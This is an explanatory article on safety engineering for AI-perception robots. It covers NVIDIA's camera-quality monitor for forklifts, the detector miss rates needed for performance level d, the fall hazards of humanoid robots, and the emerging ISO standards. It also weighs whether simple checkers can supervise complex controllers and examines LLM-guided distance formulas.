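The program that checks image quality first records what each camera's images normally look like over a set period, then scores every new frame against that baseline. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, it marks a camera as invalid if the frames differ greatly from the baseline, something covers or fogs the lens, or the video stream is lost or damaged. Each camera is also marked invalid at the start, until its first frames pass the checks.

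The monitor should catch steam, a failed lamp or a cardboard box in front of the lens. It would not catch a failure to detect a worker crouching behind a pallet in a sharp, well-lit image, because nothing is wrong with the image. If the lens was already dirty when the monitor learned its baseline, it would treat the dirt as normal.

Responding to a bad camera takes as much care as detecting one. NVIDIA's launch article says that the system falls back on the forklift's own sensors when conditions deteriorate. The *Integration Guide* tells developers to discard reports from an invalid camera, and lists the failure of all sensors among the faults that lock the onboard limits on. Suppose a dock has three cameras, and steam blocks the only one that can see behind a stack of boxes. The other two may still report an empty floor, so whoever adapts the software to the dock has to make sure losing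 this camera also restores the limits.

A newer program checks whether the neural network's software is working and sending valid data. In the current release, if this check fails, the decision program stops acting on the network's reports, but the failure doesn't trigger a safe state. If the forklift's sensors were muted at that moment, a report that a person had entered the area might have no effect unless another check intervened. NVIDIA says this behavior is not validated for safety use and lets developers leave the checking program out.

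A monitor meant to guard against missed workers would have to predict when the network is likely to overlook someone, which is harder than measuring image quality. Its developers could test it by measuring what share of people the network detects in the images the monitor accepts. The result would apply to the dock only if the test images resembled those captured there.

### How often a detector may miss someone

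Performance level (PL) d, common for robot safety functions, allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. That limit mainly concerns faulty components, but counting a missed person as a dangerous failure gives a rough idea of how reliable a detector has to be.

Suppose people enter the loading area five times an hour while the forklift's sensors are muted. To stay below 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, the system must miss fewer than one entry in

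5 / 10⁻⁶ = 5,000,000.

Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 15 million entries in a row without a miss. One dock would need 3 million hours, or more than 340 years. A thousand docks could provide the data in about four months, if they were similar and nobody changed the network during that time. After retraining, the old results would not be direct evidence about the new network.

Published error rates for single images are far higher. CityPersons is a public benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car. On its standard measure, strong detectors from around 2020 missed roughly one in ten mostly visible pedestrians and several times that share of largely hidden ones. Newer detectors and fixed cameras in a well-lit warehouse should do better.

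A dock system also captures many frames of the same person, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a pallet that hides a worker in one will probably hide the worker in the next. The detector's misses are therefore not independent. If they were, a detector that missed a person in 10 percent of frames would miss the person in ten successive frames only once in 10 billion times.

Extra cameras help more because they see the worker from different angles. Suppose each of two cameras misses one entry in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both cameras miss one entry in a million. If 5 percent of the misses have a cause that affects both cameras, such as an unusual posture that the network doesn't recognize, both miss about one in 20,000. The two channels of a safety controller can also fail together from a shared cause.

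NVIDIA's documentation for the forklift design does not give the rate at which the system misses people. The latest release includes a preview tool for measuring the system's errors in simulation. The simulator records exactly where every person is, and the tool checks whether the alarm starts and stops at the right time. Developers can easily test thousands of dangerous situations this way, although simulated workers may lack the unusual clothing and postures that cause the system to miss real people.

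Reducing the number of entries would also help. If a simple barrier cut them from five an hour to one a day, the permitted miss rate would rise from one in 5 million to about one in 42,000. Showing that the detector meets this rate would take far less evidence, but the barrier would remove some of the freedom of movement that the cameras were meant to provide.

### Humanoids that fall without power

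A forklift can reach a safe state by stopping where it is, but a two-legged robot may fall over if its power is cut. Amit Goel, a product manager at NVIDIA, told Quartz (2026) that coming to a stop "is not enough for a humanoid robot".

Consider a humanoid that weighs 65 kg and has its center of mass 0.9 m above the floor. As it falls, it can release up to

65 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 570 joules,

more than five times the energy of the 50-kg robot arm and load moving at 2 m/s in the earlier example. If the robot is 1.75 m tall, it can hit someone more than a meter and a half away.

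The American company Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories. In September 2026 it unveiled a new version for work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's center of mass, which should make it much less likely to topple if it then loses power.

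To reach that position, the humanoid needs its motors, balance sensors and controller to keep working throughout the descent. Engineers call this a category 1 stop: the machine comes to rest under control and then switches off. To keep the power on despite a fault, designers can, for example, wire two supplies in parallel, the reverse of the two switches in series in a robot cell, but then both supplies have to disconnect before the robot is off.

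The robot also has to detect the person early enough. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* includes an example in which external cameras measure the distance between Digit and a person:

- Above 2 m, the robot works normally.
- Between 1 and 2 m, it slows down.
- Below 1 m, it makes an emergency stop.

Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers the last meter in about 0.6 seconds. During that time, the network has to find the person, the software has to send the command, and the robot has to finish stopping. The receiving program alone collects commands for 100 milliseconds before it carries out the most cautious one. One meter is also less than the height of the humanoid in the example above, so the robot could still hit the person if it fell. Developers can change these distances but would have to base them on how the particular robot stops.

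A lost connection takes longer to detect. The software for this example should receive a signal every two seconds, and by default it treats the connection as lost after ten missed signals, or about 20 seconds. Other checks, such as one for outdated decisions, may react sooner. A safety PLC's watchdog typically reacts within a fraction of a second.

Existing standards offer little guidance on balancing robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume machines are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

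The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work on it began in mid-2025. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company taking part in the work, describes multi-day meetings in which manufacturers and safety engineers debate the wording in detail. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a parallel European project started in January 2026.

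By June 2026, ISO had circulated a committee draft for comment, with further rounds of voting to come. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. A second part will cover complete applications, including how to integrate such a robot into a particular workplace. Until both parts are finished, manufacturers have to use their own risk assessments and more general standards to justify a safe state such as kneeling.

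### Can a simple checker supervise a complex controller?

A common way to make a complex robot safer is to add a checker, a small, simple program that can override the main controller. *The "Small Brain vs. Big Brain" Problem in Autonomous Robotics Safety* (Binet, June 2026) argues that this doesn't work for autonomous robots. To judge whether the controller's plan is dangerous, the checker would need to understand the situation as well as the controller does, which would make it just as complex and hard to verify. A checker without that understanding reacts only when danger is close, and may make things worse. In Binet's example, a vehicle tries to avoid a pebble while a heavy truck that can't stop is right behind it.

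The argument is convincing for a checker that has to judge the whole plan, but keeping a machine within physical limits usually takes much less understanding than doing its task. To load a trailer, a forklift has to recognize pallets, plan a route and place each load. To avoid a collision, a checker mainly needs the distance to the nearest object, the speed and the braking ability. A forklift that brakes at 2 m/s² from a speed of 1 m/s travels

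1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m

before it stops, whether the object ahead is a person or a box. Sharif, whose company sells robot safety software, accordingly wants a predictable "safety kernel" alongside trained perception, so that the robot still behaves safely if the perception fails.

The reply works only where stopping is safe and frequent stops are acceptable. Stopping is not safe for Binet's vehicle or for a humanoid halfway through a step. The forklift in the trailer already has a simple checker in its onboard sensors, but NVIDIA's design mutes them because they stop the forklift too often. Whatever replaces them has to distinguish people from cargo, so for this task Binet is right that the checker needs some of the controller's understanding.

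An intermediate solution would be to enforce a strict speed limit while the sensors are muted. A forklift and load weighing 5 tonnes have 10,000 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s, but only 225 joules at 0.3 m/s. The lower speed also gives a person more time to get out of the way and shortens the stopping distance. A speed limit can't fully replace detection, because even a slow forklift can crush someone against a trailer wall.

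Binet proposes recording logs of the situations a robot will meet and verifying the software against them. The software has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result. Binet's company, Copper Robotics, makes a system for running robots this way. Replaying logs on deterministic software would help engineers reproduce an accident and confirm that a correction works. But a log can test only the situations it contains, and a deterministic detector that misses a crouching worker will miss the same worker in every replay. Showing that such misses are rare enough would still take something like the 15 million entries calculated above.

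### Standards for trained components

Functional safety standards require engineers to specify what each part should do and recognize when it has failed, which is difficult for a neural network. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a paper from the safety controller maker Omron, notes that diagnosing a network's judgments is not common practice. The two processors in a safety PLC should always produce the same output, so a difference reveals a fault. But two separately trained networks can classify an image differently when neither is faulty, and they can also give the same wrong answer.

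ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, offers guidance on this subject but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their role in a safety function and by how well existing engineering methods can assess the technology. The forklift's detector has one of the most demanding roles, because its output leads to an automatic decision about whether to protect someone.

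ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, was still in development when NVIDIA launched Halos in June. NVIDIA has a leading role in writing it and also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how robot makers use NVIDIA's safety products. Agility is using the laboratory to check Digit's safety software and AI components against TR 5469 and two established safety standards. An outside certification company then makes the final decision, which is important because NVIDIA sells the computer, helps write the standard and carries out the first inspection.

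The EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027. SiliconANGLE reports that it will require a conformity assessment for machines with "self-evolving behavior", a phrase that could cover any robot running on a large AI model. But the regulation doesn't clearly define the requirements or explain how to certify such a machine. A detector whose weights stay fixed after installation is easier to assess than one that keeps learning, because inspectors can at least test the version that will be used.

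### From written rules to a distance check

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype that uses a language model only during design. The model reads a safety standard and helps turn it into a formula, which engineers are supposed to verify. While the robot is working, fixed software compares the formula with distances from a trained person detector. For the robot to keep moving, the distance d has to satisfy

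d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b,

where v is the highest speed at which the robot and the person can approach each other, T is the delay before the system sends its command, and b is the robot's braking distance.

The detector and the fixed software run on two identical small computers, each with its own power supply. The computers monitor each other, so one can keep protecting people while the other restarts. The researchers aim to reach PL d with inexpensive parts, but they don't claim that the prototype is certified.

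In three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker, the average delay was between 35 and 40 milliseconds. The longest was 58 milliseconds, in which time a person walks about 9 cm. The system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38. It took about two seconds to report a sensor fault because the researchers had set a long waiting time to avoid false alarms. The tests measured response time and fault handling, but not how often the system misses a person. If both computers run the same detector on similar images, both can miss the same worker.

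The formula can also give too short a distance. Take the earlier example of a robot that approaches at 1 m/s and travels 10 cm while braking for 0.2 seconds, and a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s. With a delay of 58 milliseconds, the formula requires

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30 m.

But the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Over the whole 0.258 seconds, the person covers about 0.41 m and the robot 0.16 m. The distance should therefore be at least 0.57 m, before any allowance for an outstretched arm or an error in measuring the position. Both computers could apply the shorter distance without a fault, so the redundant hardware can't catch this kind of mistake and the engineers' verification has to.

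### Rules that depend on the situation

Huang and colleagues also want safety systems to recognize unauthorized objects and dangerous behavior, such as a worker suddenly moving toward the robot. They measured recognition with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen abnormal example a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

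| Task | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual objects or processes | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Unusual human behavior | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

These models ran on a separate workstation. Their results are much too weak for a protective stop, because an average of 0.75 means the system scores the normal behavior higher in one comparison out of four. On one set of industrial recordings, it did slightly worse than guessing.

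Other research tries to make robots that run on large AI models follow rules about context. Huang and colleagues describe two such systems. SafeGate takes safety constraints from written instructions and uses a logic solver to block dangerous commands before the robot carries them out. Safety Chip turns written rules into formulas about the order of events and checks the robot's plan against them.

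The logic in these systems can be exact once the rule and the facts are in a form the solver can use. Suppose the rule is "never carry an open container of liquid over electrical equipment". A solver can reject a path that takes object A over object B, but it relies on a trained model to identify A as a full cup and B as a laptop. If the model labels the full cup as empty, the solver will approve the path even though its logic is correct.

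Google's Gemini Robotics models can detect people entering a robot's working area and are designed to stop the robot in response. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and says that users are responsible for operating the models and their equipment safely. A factory that uses such a model near people therefore still needs a separate protective system, and has to decide whether that system can rely on simple sensors or needs its own trained detector.
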